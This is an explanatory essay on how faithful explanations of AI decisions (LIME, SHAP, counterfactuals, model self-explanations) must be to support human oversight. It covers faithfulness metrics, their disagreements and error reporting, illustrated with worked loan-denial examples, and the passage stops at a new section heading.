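# How accurate must explanations of AI decisions be to support human oversight?

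## What is an explanation of an AI decision, and what does an overseer need it for?

An explanation of an AI decision is an account of why a system produced a particular output from a particular input, such as why it turned down a loan application or marked an X-ray as abnormal. In the 1970s, MYCIN, a medical program for diagnosing bacterial infections, already had a substantial explanation component (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025, *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*). MYCIN used if-then rules that a doctor could read, but most current systems learn from data, and they store what they learn as numbers that nobody can read as a set of reasons. Engineers call such a model a black box, and the research field that tries to make its decisions understandable is called explainable AI.

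One reader of these explanations is the overseer, who checks an AI system's decisions and can approve, override or stop them. Apart from the output itself, much of what an overseer can learn about a decision comes from the explanation. Most explanations are simplified approximations of the model, so they misdescribe it in some cases.

In *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, Besold and Uckelman (2018) argue that a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, lets the hearer act in a better informed way, and is at least approximately true. They point out that telling a rejected applicant that the algorithm output "no" gives a reason but no insight. They leave open how close to the truth the reason must be.

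### Kinds of explanation

Some models are short enough to read and so serve as their own explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives an example that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the model's error rates are similar to those of COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that US courts use, which takes in more than 130 factors.

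When a model is too large to read, engineers can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model has decided. One popular kind is feature attribution, which gives each input factor a number for its share in the output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) presents a method called LIME, which makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model diagnoses flu, and the doctor sees sneezing and headache listed as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

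Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP starts from the model's average output, adds the facts of the case one at a time, and records how far each one moves the output. Because the movement can depend on the order, SHAP averages over all possible orders. Suppose a lender's model puts the average risk of default at 10 per cent and one applicant's at 30. If income is added first, it moves the figure by 6 points and debt then moves it by 14. If debt is added first, each moves it by 10. SHAP therefore assigns 8 points to income and 12 to debt, which add up to the 20-point difference.

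LIME's weighted sum holds only for cases close to the one it explains. A surrogate model is a simple stand-in for the whole system. For instance, engineers train a decision tree to reproduce a neural network's outputs, then read the tree. Besold and Uckelman note that making a system easier to understand usually means losing some fidelity to the original.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the facts that would have changed the result, without describing how the model works internally. For example, the bank would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been 5,000 higher. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed this form for people subject to automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They look for the smallest possible change with everything else held constant. Several counterfactuals can be true of the same decision,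 and Wachter and colleagues think a varied set may often help more than the single closest one.

A language model can also explain its own answer in words, either when asked or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. The applicant might read that "existing debts are high relative to income". Such explanations are the easiest kind to follow, but they need not reflect what the model computed. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) made this point in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* about an earlier design, in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people have written. The generator learns to write like those people, with no guarantee that its explanations are faithful to the model's computation.

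### Accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes what the model's output depended on, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to a person. Both differ from the accuracy of the decision, which depends on the world and not on the explanation. In a loan denial, any one of the three can fail while the other two hold.

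An explanation can be faithful and plausible even when the decision is wrong. Suppose a model rejects a loan applicant because of her debts, but she would have repaid the loan. An explanation that cites her debts is faithful because her debts did cause the rejection, and plausible because the loan officer finds that reason sensible.

Now suppose the model rejects an applicant who would have defaulted. It relied on his postcode, but the officer reads that the reason was unstable employment, a factor the model does not use. The decision is right, and the explanation is plausible but not faithful.

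For a third applicant, who would also have defaulted, the model relied on the hour he submitted the form, because in the bank's records people who applied at that hour defaulted more often. The explanation correctly reports this reason, which the officer thinks is absurd.

A faithful explanation can be useful even when it looks absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy on held-out examples. LIME's explanation of how it classified one message gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy came from this quirk of the data, which a more reassuring explanation would have hidden.

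Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it misrepresents how the model reached its output. For example, a judge might wrongly assume that the explanation of a reoffending score reflects how the model produced it. People cannot assess faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Better decisions do not show that explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the explanations look better when the model is right, but none of the explanations would reflect how the model reached its output.

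People can also confuse an explanation of the model with an explanation of the world. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "why am I not creditworthy?" Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that answering the first question does not answer the second, however accurate the model and faithful the explanation. Testing can show that a model's predictions match outcomes, and a faithful explanation shows what the model used to make them, but establishing whether debt causes default requires other evidence. Oh and Jin are writing about scientific research, but a loan officer who reads "high debt" as a finding about the applicant's prospects makes the same mistake.

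### Omission and false attribution

One of the two ways an explanation can be unfaithful is by omitting a factor the model relied on. Martens and colleagues describe a lender who truthfully tells a woman that she would have got the loan with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller request. The lender does not tell her that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man.

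A false attribution is a claim that the model relied on a factor it did not use. Rudin's main example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica's journalists fitted a linear surrogate that included race and concluded that the score depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. When factors are correlated, a surrogate can closely match a model's outputs while relying on a factor the model does not use.

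One explanation can commit both faults. The officer who read about unstable employment got a false attribution, and the postcode was an omission.

### What each task needs to be true

The overseer's work includes at least four tasks, and they do not all need the same things from an explanation.

To judge a single decision, an overseer needs to know which facts in that case influenced the output and in which direction, but not how the model works in general. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that a meaningful explanation must at least be locally faithful, which means it must match how the model behaves on cases close to the one being explained. The overseer also needs to know what the model ignored. According to Rudin, the COMPAS risk score does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account. Judges are supposed to factor it in themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this.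 A judge who assumes that the score already covers the charge will leave it out, so an explanation that shows only the factors the model used can still mislead.

An auditor has to examine many decisions together to detect a pattern of improper reasons, such as reliance on sex or race. Someone reading a thousand explanations can tolerate some scattered errors. But if the explanation method never shows the improper factor, the auditor will not detect it however many cases they read. If the method instead shows an improper factor that the model did not use, the auditor may condemn the model for something it does not do. The auditor also cannot assume that what matters in one case matters generally. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features important to the model overall may be unimportant in a particular decision, and vice versa.

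Finding the cause of a failure is probably the task that needs the least accurate explanations. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, retells the example of a classifier that LIME showed was using snow in the picture to tell wolves from huskies. An engineer can test a lead like this by removing the snow and running the model again, so a false lead wastes little more than time. Even Rudin allows that an approximate explanation would have been enough to expose a hospital model that was picking up the word "portable" printed on X-ray images, which described the equipment rather than the patient's condition. But the explanation does need enough detail. Rudin shows two heat maps of the same photograph of a dog, one marking the image regions behind the label "Siberian husky" and the other those behind "transverse flute". The two look almost the same. They show which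 parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Answering to the person affected is much less forgiving. Wachter and colleagues list three things that such a person may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what would change it next time. Fleisher holds that a reason given to a loan applicant must be what really drove the decision; if the bank says "low income" and the model used something else, it has failed to respect the applicant's claim to an explanation. False attribution sends people off to mend the wrong thing. Omission is as bad for anyone who wants to contest, since the missing factor may be the very ground of complaint. (What the law requires in these cases is a separate matter.)

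### Why post-hoc explanations are imperfect

Some of the error in explanations comes from the methods that produce them. LIME and SHAP usually work from samples, and Martens and colleagues note that running SHAP software twice on the same case with different random seeds can give two different sets of important features. Explanations are also limited by the terms they use. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that no list of image patches can express that.

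Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong." An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. So any explanation simpler than the model is inaccurate somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and an overseer who cannot tell whether a given explanation is correct cannot trust it or the model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use readable models. She finds that they lose little or no accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-defined factors, and at the time of writing she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box.

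Hardly anyone disputes Rudin's premise that an explanation of a black-box model cannot be completely faithful to it. Ribeiro and colleagues say much the same about their own method, and Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". But Jacovi and Goldberg also caution those who, like Rudin, prefer models that are readable by design, because that readability is "a claim until proven otherwise". Researchers had come to doubt this claim for attention, a component of language models that many had taken for a built-in explanation.

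The 90 per cent figure is less troubling than it looks, at least for surrogates, because an overseer with access to both models can run them on the case in hand and discard the explanation if their outputs differ. It is harder to detect a surrogate that gives the same output as the model for different reasons, as may have happened with COMPAS, and an agreement rate cannot reveal this. The argument also applies mainly to explanations that try to stand in for the model. A counterfactual claims much less. "Approved had income been 5,000 higher" can be exactly true, and anyone able to run the model can check it. But because a counterfactual says so little, it may leave out important information.

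Fleisher replies to Rudin that a simplification can be false in detail and still be true about what matters. The ideal gas law, for example, ignores interactions between gas molecules. Under ordinary conditions these interactions barely affect the pressure, and leaving them out shows which quantities do affect it. On this view, LIME does something similar when it sets the weight of a minor factor to zero. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science does not demand strict truth, but she also wants a way to separate legitimate idealisation from deceptive explanation.

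The reply defeats the claim that an approximate explanation can never give understanding, but it does not show that any particular one does. Fleisher limits the comparison to cases "where things go well". Physicists know when the gas law breaks down, but for a LIME explanation of one loan decision, somebody has to find out when the simplification breaks down. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that software can estimate how well the weighted sum fits the altered copies and show the user the result. Without an estimate like this, an overseer cannot know whether the simplification holds for the case they are reviewing.

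## How is the faithfulness of an explanation measured?

Evaluators cannot directly measure the faithfulness of an explanation of a black-box model, because they have no correct explanation to compare it with. Instead, they work out what the explanation implies about the model's behaviour, change the input accordingly, and run the model to see whether the implication holds. For example, if the explanation of a loan refusal names late payments, the predicted risk should fall when the evaluator replaces the late payments with a clean record.

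*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a credit example small enough to work through by hand. A lender's model predicts the log-odds of default, a scale on which the effects of separate factors can be added and a higher number means a riskier applicant. Delinquency (a record of late payments) adds 3, and inquiries (recent applications for credit elsewhere) add 2.5. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's credit limit) add 4, but only when both are present. An applicant with all four problems scores 9.5 more than an applicant with none. The lender refuses her and has to send her a notice of its main reasons, with room for only two.

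### Removing the stated reasons, or keeping only them

Two widely used measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that highlight the words behind an answer. Let x be the full input, R the set of words or factors that the explanation names, and s the model's score for the output it originally gave. Then:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

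sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the factors named in the explanation. The evaluator removes those factors and measures how far the model's score falls, with a larger drop indicating a better explanation. Sufficiency tests whether the named factors are enough to produce the output by themselves. For this test, the evaluator removes everything else, so a smaller drop is better.

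In the credit example, removing a factor means giving the applicant a clean record on it. Three possible notices then score as follows.

| Reasons in the notice | Score without them | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Score with only them | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency, inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Short history, delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Short history, high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |

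The notice that names short history and delinquency scores best of the three on comprehensiveness but worst on sufficiency. The notice that names delinquency and inquiries scores best on sufficiency. This example uses log-odds where DeYoung and colleagues use probabilities, but converting the scores would not change either ranking, because higher log-odds always mean a higher probability.

The two measures disagree because short history and high utilisation have an effect only together. Removing short history eliminates their whole joint effect of 4, so it looks important on comprehensiveness, but keeping it without high utilisation adds nothing, so it looks irrelevant on sufficiency. If each factor added its own amount regardless of the others, the measures would always agree, because naming a factor would increase the drop and reduce the shortfall by the same amount. The opposite disagreement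 occurs when either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty. An explanation that names only one of them scores well on sufficiency, because that factor alone keeps the penalty in place, but badly on comprehensiveness, because the other factor keeps the penalty in place when the named one is removed.

Both measures are better at detecting omission than false attribution. The notice naming delinquency and inquiries has a shortfall of 4, which is exactly the effect of the factors it leaves out, though the number does not show which factors those are. If the lender added the applicant's postcode to that notice and the model ignored postcodes, the scores would stay at 5.5 and 4, because removing or keeping the postcode would not change the model's output. A false attribution worsens the scores only if it replaces a real reason, so comparisons are informative only between explanations of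 similar length. DeYoung and colleagues either cut each explanation to the average length of the passages people had marked in that dataset, or averaged the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words.

Their results show that one explanation can be more plausible than another but less faithful. On a set of film reviews, attention weights agreed more closely than LIME with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280, with random weights at 0.259. But removing the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's probability by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention. The gap was wider on a fact-checking dataset, where the drop was 0.212 for LIME, 0.037 for attention and 0.034 for words ranked at random, so attention was hardly better than chance on this measure.

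### Deletion and insertion curves

Many explanations rank the whole input instead of picking out a few parts. For image classifiers the usual form is a heat map, which researchers call a saliency map, giving every pixel a degree of importance. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed testing the ranking with two curves. For the deletion curve, the evaluator removes pixels a few at a time, starting with the most important, and records the model's probability for the original label at each step. For the insertion curve, the evaluator starts with a blurred or blank image and restores pixels in the same order. The score in each case is the area under the curve, which is roughly an average over the steps:

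deletion = average over k of s(x without the top k pixels)

insertion = average over k of s(the top k pixels alone)

A small deletion area is good because it means the probability collapsed early, and a large insertion area is good because it means the probability recovered early. The curves in effect measure comprehensiveness and sufficiency at every length, and they test the claimed order of importance.

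Deletion and insertion tests can also disagree in the same way. Suppose one explanation ranks the applicant's problems as delinquency, inquiries, short history and high utilisation. Deleting them in that order lowers the score from 9.5 to 6.5, 4, 0 and 0. A second explanation moves short history to the front, and the score falls faster, from 9.5 to 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0, so the deletion test favours the second explanation. The insertion test favours the first, because restoring the problems in its order raises the score from 0 to 3, 5.5, 5.5 and 9.5, while the second explanation's order raises it more slowly, from 0 to 0, 3, 5.5 and 9.5.

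On real images, the style of the heat map also affects the score. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours maps that mark a few regions sharply, while insertion favours maps that spread importance more widely, because they restore more of the useful secondary information early on. The paper recommends deletion because its first steps stay close to the real image, whereas insertion from a black image starts far from it.

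### Infidelity

All the measures so far use a list or a ranking. None of them checks the numbers in a feature attribution, so an explanation could put the right factors in the right order and still be wildly wrong about their size. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, treat an attribution as a set of predictions about how the output will change:

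infidelity = average over I of ( φ · I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )²

Here φ is the list of attributions and I is a change that the evaluator makes to the input. The term φ · I multiplies each factor's attribution by how much that factor changed and adds up the results, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The term s(x) − s(x − I) is the actual change in output when the evaluator runs the model. The measure squares the difference between the predicted and actual changes and averages it over many changes to the input, so a perfect score is zero.

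An explanation's measured infidelity depends on which changes the evaluator makes. For the credit applicant, Shapley values, the averages over orderings that SHAP estimates, split the joint effect of short history and high utilisation, giving 2 to each, with 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. Occlusion, which removes one factor at a time and records the drop, gives 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If the evaluator also removes one factor at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of zero, while the Shapley values are off by 2 on two of the four factors, for an infidelity of 2. If the evaluator removes all four factors at once, the real drop is 9.5. The Shapley values add up to 9.5, for an infidelity of zero, while the occlusion values add up to 13.5, for an infidelity of 16.

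Yeh and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Occlusion is the best explanation for changes that remove one factor at a time. The gradient, which is the rate at which the output responds to each factor, is best for tiny changes to single factors. Shapley values are best for removing random groups of factors, when very small and very large groups get extra weight. An explanation method can therefore do best in an infidelity comparison simply because the evaluator chose the kind of change for which it is optimal.

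Unlike comprehensiveness and sufficiency, infidelity penalises false attribution. If an explanation gives the unused postcode a weight of 1, it wrongly implies that changing the postcode will change the output.

Yeh and colleagues also measure sensitivity, meaning how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Overseers might well want stable explanations, but a stable explanation is not necessarily faithful, since one that is the same for every input is perfectly stable and conveys nothing about the model. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate smoothing, which averages the explanations of neighbouring inputs, often improved both stability and fidelity.

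### Inputs unlike any the model has seen

Removing factors can produce inputs that do not occur in reality. For example, an evaluator might replace a 19-year-old applicant's credit history with one that spans twenty years. The training data contained no such applicant, so the model's output may be close to arbitrary. Blanking out hundreds of pixels in a photograph creates the same problem. If the score drops, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model had relied on the missing pixels or whether the score fell because the altered picture was so unusual. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, point out that nobody can know in advance which way of replacing pixels will avoid this problem.

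Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, responded with a test called remove-and-retrain. The evaluator runs an explanation method on every image in the dataset, removes the pixels it ranks highest, and trains a new model from scratch on the altered images. Because the new model is trained on images with missing pixels, their unfamiliarity no longer lowers its accuracy. If its accuracy still falls sharply, the missing pixels carried information that the remaining ones could not replace. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data in which they knew which features were informative. Accuracy held steady until they had removed 75 per cent of the features and began removing the informative ones.

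Some popular methods do poorly on this test. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports an experiment on DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and two gradient-based methods. With the rankings from these methods, the new models kept their original accuracy until 70 per cent of the pixels had been removed.

But remove-and-retrain tests the data more than it tests the model that the overseer has to check. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcodes, and the file also includes the average income of the applicant's area. After the evaluator removes the postcodes, a new model can learn to use area income instead and be just as accurate. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of the information is removed. An auditor who concluded from the steady accuracy that postcodes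 did not matter would be wrong about the original model.

The test may also be biased toward blurry explanations. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* reports that one method scored about as well as the best ones once the researchers smoothed its heat maps. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that blurry explanations persistently score better on the test.

The test also requires training many models. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each explanation method at each level of removal. It requires access to the model too, and Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, object that people often use post-hoc explanations because they lack that access. Finally, as Tomsett and colleagues note, the test grades the explanation method as a whole, so it cannot show whether the explanation of a particular decision is faithful.

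### Randomisation checks

An evaluator can also randomise the model while leaving the input unchanged, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A model stores what it has learned in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so an explanation of what it learned should change when those numbers are randomised. In a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, for instance, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights w₁ and w₂, so randomising the weights randomises the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues compared heat maps from trained networks with heat maps from the same networks after randomising all the layers, or one layer at a time. They also trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels and compared its heat maps with those of the original.

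Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues observed that the heat maps from these methods did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data. Such maps can look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects in the picture, but an overseer would see much the same map whatever the network had learned.

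This test checks only whether an explanation depends on what the model learned. That is a much weaker requirement than faithfulness, and an explanation can pass while getting most of the details wrong. Failing is not always conclusive either, because the result depends on the images, as Yona and Greenfeld (2021) showed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They built images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks for which only one of the objects determined the label. On these images, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and it passed the test because its maps looked different from those of a random network.

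### How far the measures and methods disagree

In the credit example, the measures disagree because of a deliberately added interaction, but experiments on ordinary models and data have also found plenty of disagreement. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) reports that common measures for language models give conflicting results about which explanations are more faithful. Studies using image and tabular data have examined the causes more closely.

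Tomsett and colleagues trained a network to sort small photographs into ten classes and explained its outputs on 10,000 test images with four methods. They also tested an edge detector, which marks the outlines in a picture without using the network. When they deleted the most relevant pixels first, either SHAP or a simple gradient method ranked first, depending on whether they filled the gaps with random colours or the average colour. They then deleted the least relevant pixels first, which should hardly affect the output if the explanation is faithful. The ranking reversed, and the edge detector was one of the two best. It scored well without any information about the network because it gives low importance to large areas of even colour, and painting over those areas removes little that any classifier could use.

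Tomsett and colleagues also tested whether each measure ranked the methods consistently from one image to the next. They used a statistic that equals 1 when the rankings are identical for every image and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the study was 0.48, and about half were below 0.2. So the method with the best average score may well give one of the worse explanations of the image an overseer is looking at. Tomsett and colleagues note that they tested one network on one dataset, so their results show that these measures can be unreliable but not how often they are.

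When measures of faithfulness disagree, testing them on a model whose true explanations are known can show which is at fault. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) tested three measures on a logistic regression, a model simple enough that each factor's true contribution can be calculated. The test started with the true explanations and shuffled a growing share of them between cases, which should make a sound measure's scores steadily worse. Only one measure behaved this way, the one that removes factors in order of importance and tracks how the model's performance declines. The scores from a second measure, which compares explanation methods by how similar their results are, barely changed until half the cases had the wrong explanation.

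The remaining measure perturbs the k highest-ranked factors and records how far the model's output moves. It did not fall steadily as the explanations got worse. On a dataset of spam emails, with one kind of perturbation, it also ranked random numbers above the output of a real explanation method. The version of the method that came first also depended on k. One led for k up to 11, another from 12 to 41, and a third beyond that. Barr and colleagues know of no theoretical reason for choosing one value of k over another.

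Explanation methods also contradict each other. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use LIME, SHAP and similar tools at work. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial and one in which it counted against it. In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 per cent of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

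One measure Krishna and colleagues use for such conflicts is feature agreement, the share of the top k factors that two explanations have in common. For the credit applicant, Shapley values rank delinquency and inquiries as the top two factors, while occlusion ranks short history and high utilisation highest. Their feature agreement is zero, yet both explanations are correct because they describe different facts about the same model. A conflict between explanations therefore does not prove that one of them is wrong, but a data scientist who sees only the two lists cannot tell whether one is.

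### Faithful to which claim?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that conflicts like this are to be expected, because demanding faithfulness means demanding accuracy without specifying which claim must be accurate. A list of two factors could mean that the output depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. A set of attributions could be a forecast of how the output will change, a ranking, or just a way of selecting the top few factors. Until somebody decides which claim an explanation makes, there is no single answer to whether it is faithful.

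In their account, an evaluator completes the demand by making three choices:

- The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the evaluator runs the model.
- The assessment is the rule for what counts as a good result on each comparison.
- The aggregation is the way of combining those results into one number.

For infidelity, the comparisons are random changes to the input, each assessed by the squared error of the explanation's prediction, and the errors are averaged. Comprehensiveness uses a single comparison, the input without the named factors, and assesses it by the drop in score, so it needs no aggregation. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form. They also construct a model with four inputs and three explanations of the same output. Each explanation ranks first on a different one of three measures, infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The scores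 are exact, so more careful measurement could not make the three measures agree.

The choice should then depend on what the explanation is for. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices in the United States. The procedure calculates Shapley values by comparing the applicant with an approved customer, then reports the factors with the largest values. In the credit example, a notice with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Correcting delinquency would lower the applicant's score by 3 and correcting inquiries would lower it by 2.5, but correcting either short history or high utilisation would lower it by 4. If the credit bureau had misreported her utilisation, the notice would give her no reason to check it. The notice is defensible as a division of responsibility for the score, but it is poor guidance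 for someone who wants to find an error or improve her application.

Reporting the effect of correcting each factor separately would not always be better. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so this rule would attribute the penalty to neither. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notice is a reason against using the Shapley ranking, but does not determine which rule should replace it. They are firmer that the applicant should be compared with someone who only just qualified, because a notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this comparison, but the bank's researchers illustrated the procedure with a customer whose profile was well above average on every factor.

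Sound measures can disagree for this reason, but some disagreements arise because a measure is faulty. When Barr and colleagues gave a case an explanation that belonged to a different one, the explanation was unfaithful whatever its purpose, and a measure that failed to register the change was a bad one. Unrealistic inputs also make a measurement faulty, whatever claim the evaluator has in mind. And if several measures are legitimate, a lender can calculate them all and publish the one on which its notices do best. Shanklin and colleagues want evaluators to report and justify their choices. That would make such selection easier to spot, particularly if the lender had to commit to its choices before seeing the scores.

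### What a single score tells an overseer

A faithfulness score can show whether an explanation method does better than chance on a given model and task, which is enough to rule some methods out. It can also show which of two explanations of the same decision does better on one stated claim. For either purpose, the overseer needs to know what was compared with what, because the score means little by itself. DeYoung and colleagues, for example, report sufficiency scores, where lower is better. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME scored 0.389 and words ranked at random scored 0.487, so LIME beat chance. On the fact-checking dataset, attention and random ranking both scored 0.122, so attention only equalled chance, even though its score was much lower than LIME's.

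The comprehensiveness score also leaves out the cut-off at which the decision changes. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 3. Without delinquency and inquiries, the applicant would score 4 and still be refused. Without short history and delinquency, she would score 2.5 and get the loan. If the cut-off were 5, she would get the loan in both cases. The comprehensiveness scores are 5.5 and 7 wherever the cut-off lies, so a loan officer cannot use them to determine whether the refusal depended on the reasons in the notice. The officer can find out by running the model again without those reasons, if the lender gives officers the means to do so and the altered application is realistic.

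Most published scores are averages over a whole dataset, so they do not show which explanations are unfaithful. Rudin makes the same complaint about a 90 per cent agreement rate. To judge how far to trust the explanation of a particular decision, the officer would need to know how often the method fails and on what kinds of case, or have a proof that limits how wrong the explanation can be.

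## Must the error of an explanation be known, and can it be bounded?

A lender that gives its loan officers approximate explanations could also be required to tell them how often, or how far, those explanations misdescribe the model. Such a rule has no established name and is called a "known-error requirement" here. Under the weakest version, the lender reports an average error, by testing the explanation method on many decisions and finding that it was wrong in, say, 5 per cent of them. Under a stronger version, the lender gives an uncertainty with each explanation, so that the officer can see when a particular one is doubtful. Under the strongest, the lender provides an error bound, a proof that the error stays below a stated limit on every possible application.

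Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the weakest and strongest versions a mathematical form. Let f be the model, g a simpler stand-in for it, and d the distance between two outputs. Then:

average error = average over x of d(f(x), g(x))

worst-case error = largest value of d(f(x), g(x)) over all x

The average error is calculated over the applications the lender expects to receive, while the worst-case error is the largest error on any possible application. A low worst-case error guarantees a low average, but a surrogate with a low average error can still make large errors on a few people. If the only outputs are "approve" and "refuse", a surrogate that disagrees with the model on a single application has the highest possible worst-case error. Both formulas compare only outputs, so neither can be used to detect a surrogate that agrees with the model for different reasons.

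Several authors state parts of the requirement. Rudin's complaint about a 90 per cent agreement rate implies that she would not accept an average. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to a general rule in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Under its principle of explanation accuracy, an explanation should correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. NIST distinguishes this from the accuracy of the decision. Under its principle of knowledge limits, a system should operate only in the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in its output is high enough. NIST sets no figure for explanation accuracy. It applies the knowledge limits to the system's answers, and the known-error requirement in effect extends them to the explanations. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator told lenders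 that they must be able to validate the approximations behind their refusal notices. Rao wants any legal rule on explanations to specify a maximum tolerable error.

Whether the error of an explanation must be known depends on whether the reader checks the explanation before acting on it. An engineer looking for a fault will test what the explanation suggests. A loan officer who signs a refusal, or an auditor who clears a model, may not check, and an unknown error then affects the decision directly. If the officer can test the one claim that matters to her by running the model again, she no longer needs an error rate for the method.

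### Why an average is not enough

Suppose a lender makes 1,000 decisions, and 100 of them rest improperly on the applicant's postcode. Explainer A reveals the postcode in 90 of those 100 and wrongly reports it in 45 of the other 900. Explainer B reveals it in 50 and wrongly reports it in 5. Each makes 55 mistakes, so both are right in 94.5 per cent of cases.

| | Explainer A | Explainer B |
|---|---|---|
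| Improper decisions missed (of 100) | 10 | 50 |
| Proper decisions wrongly flagged (of 900) | 45 | 5 |
| Decisions described correctly (of 1,000) | 945 | 945 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 91% |
| Share of unflagged decisions that are improper | 1.2% | 5.3% |

If a missed improper decision does harm m and a needless review does harm r, A's mistakes do 10m + 45r of harm and B's do 50m + 5r. A is better exactly when m is greater than r. An auditor looking for discrimination would normally want A, because a needless review takes up staff time while a missed case leaves somebody wronged. B would suit a lender that reversed every flagged decision automatically, if wrongly reversing a sound refusal did more harm than leaving an improper one in place.

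The average also depends on how common the improper factor is. Suppose the lender uses both explainers in a region where only 10 decisions in 1,000 rest on the postcode, and each kind of error occurs at the same rate as before. B is now right in about 99 per cent of cases, although it still misses half of the improper decisions. An explainer that never mentioned postcodes would also be right in 99 per cent of cases.

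A lender therefore has to report omissions and false attributions separately. It can estimate both without inspecting the model's internals, by changing the postcode in a sample of applications and rerunning the model to see which decisions change. The sample must contain enough improper decisions to estimate the miss rate precisely. If A misses 10 out of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate is about 5 to 18 per cent.

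### An uncertainty for each case

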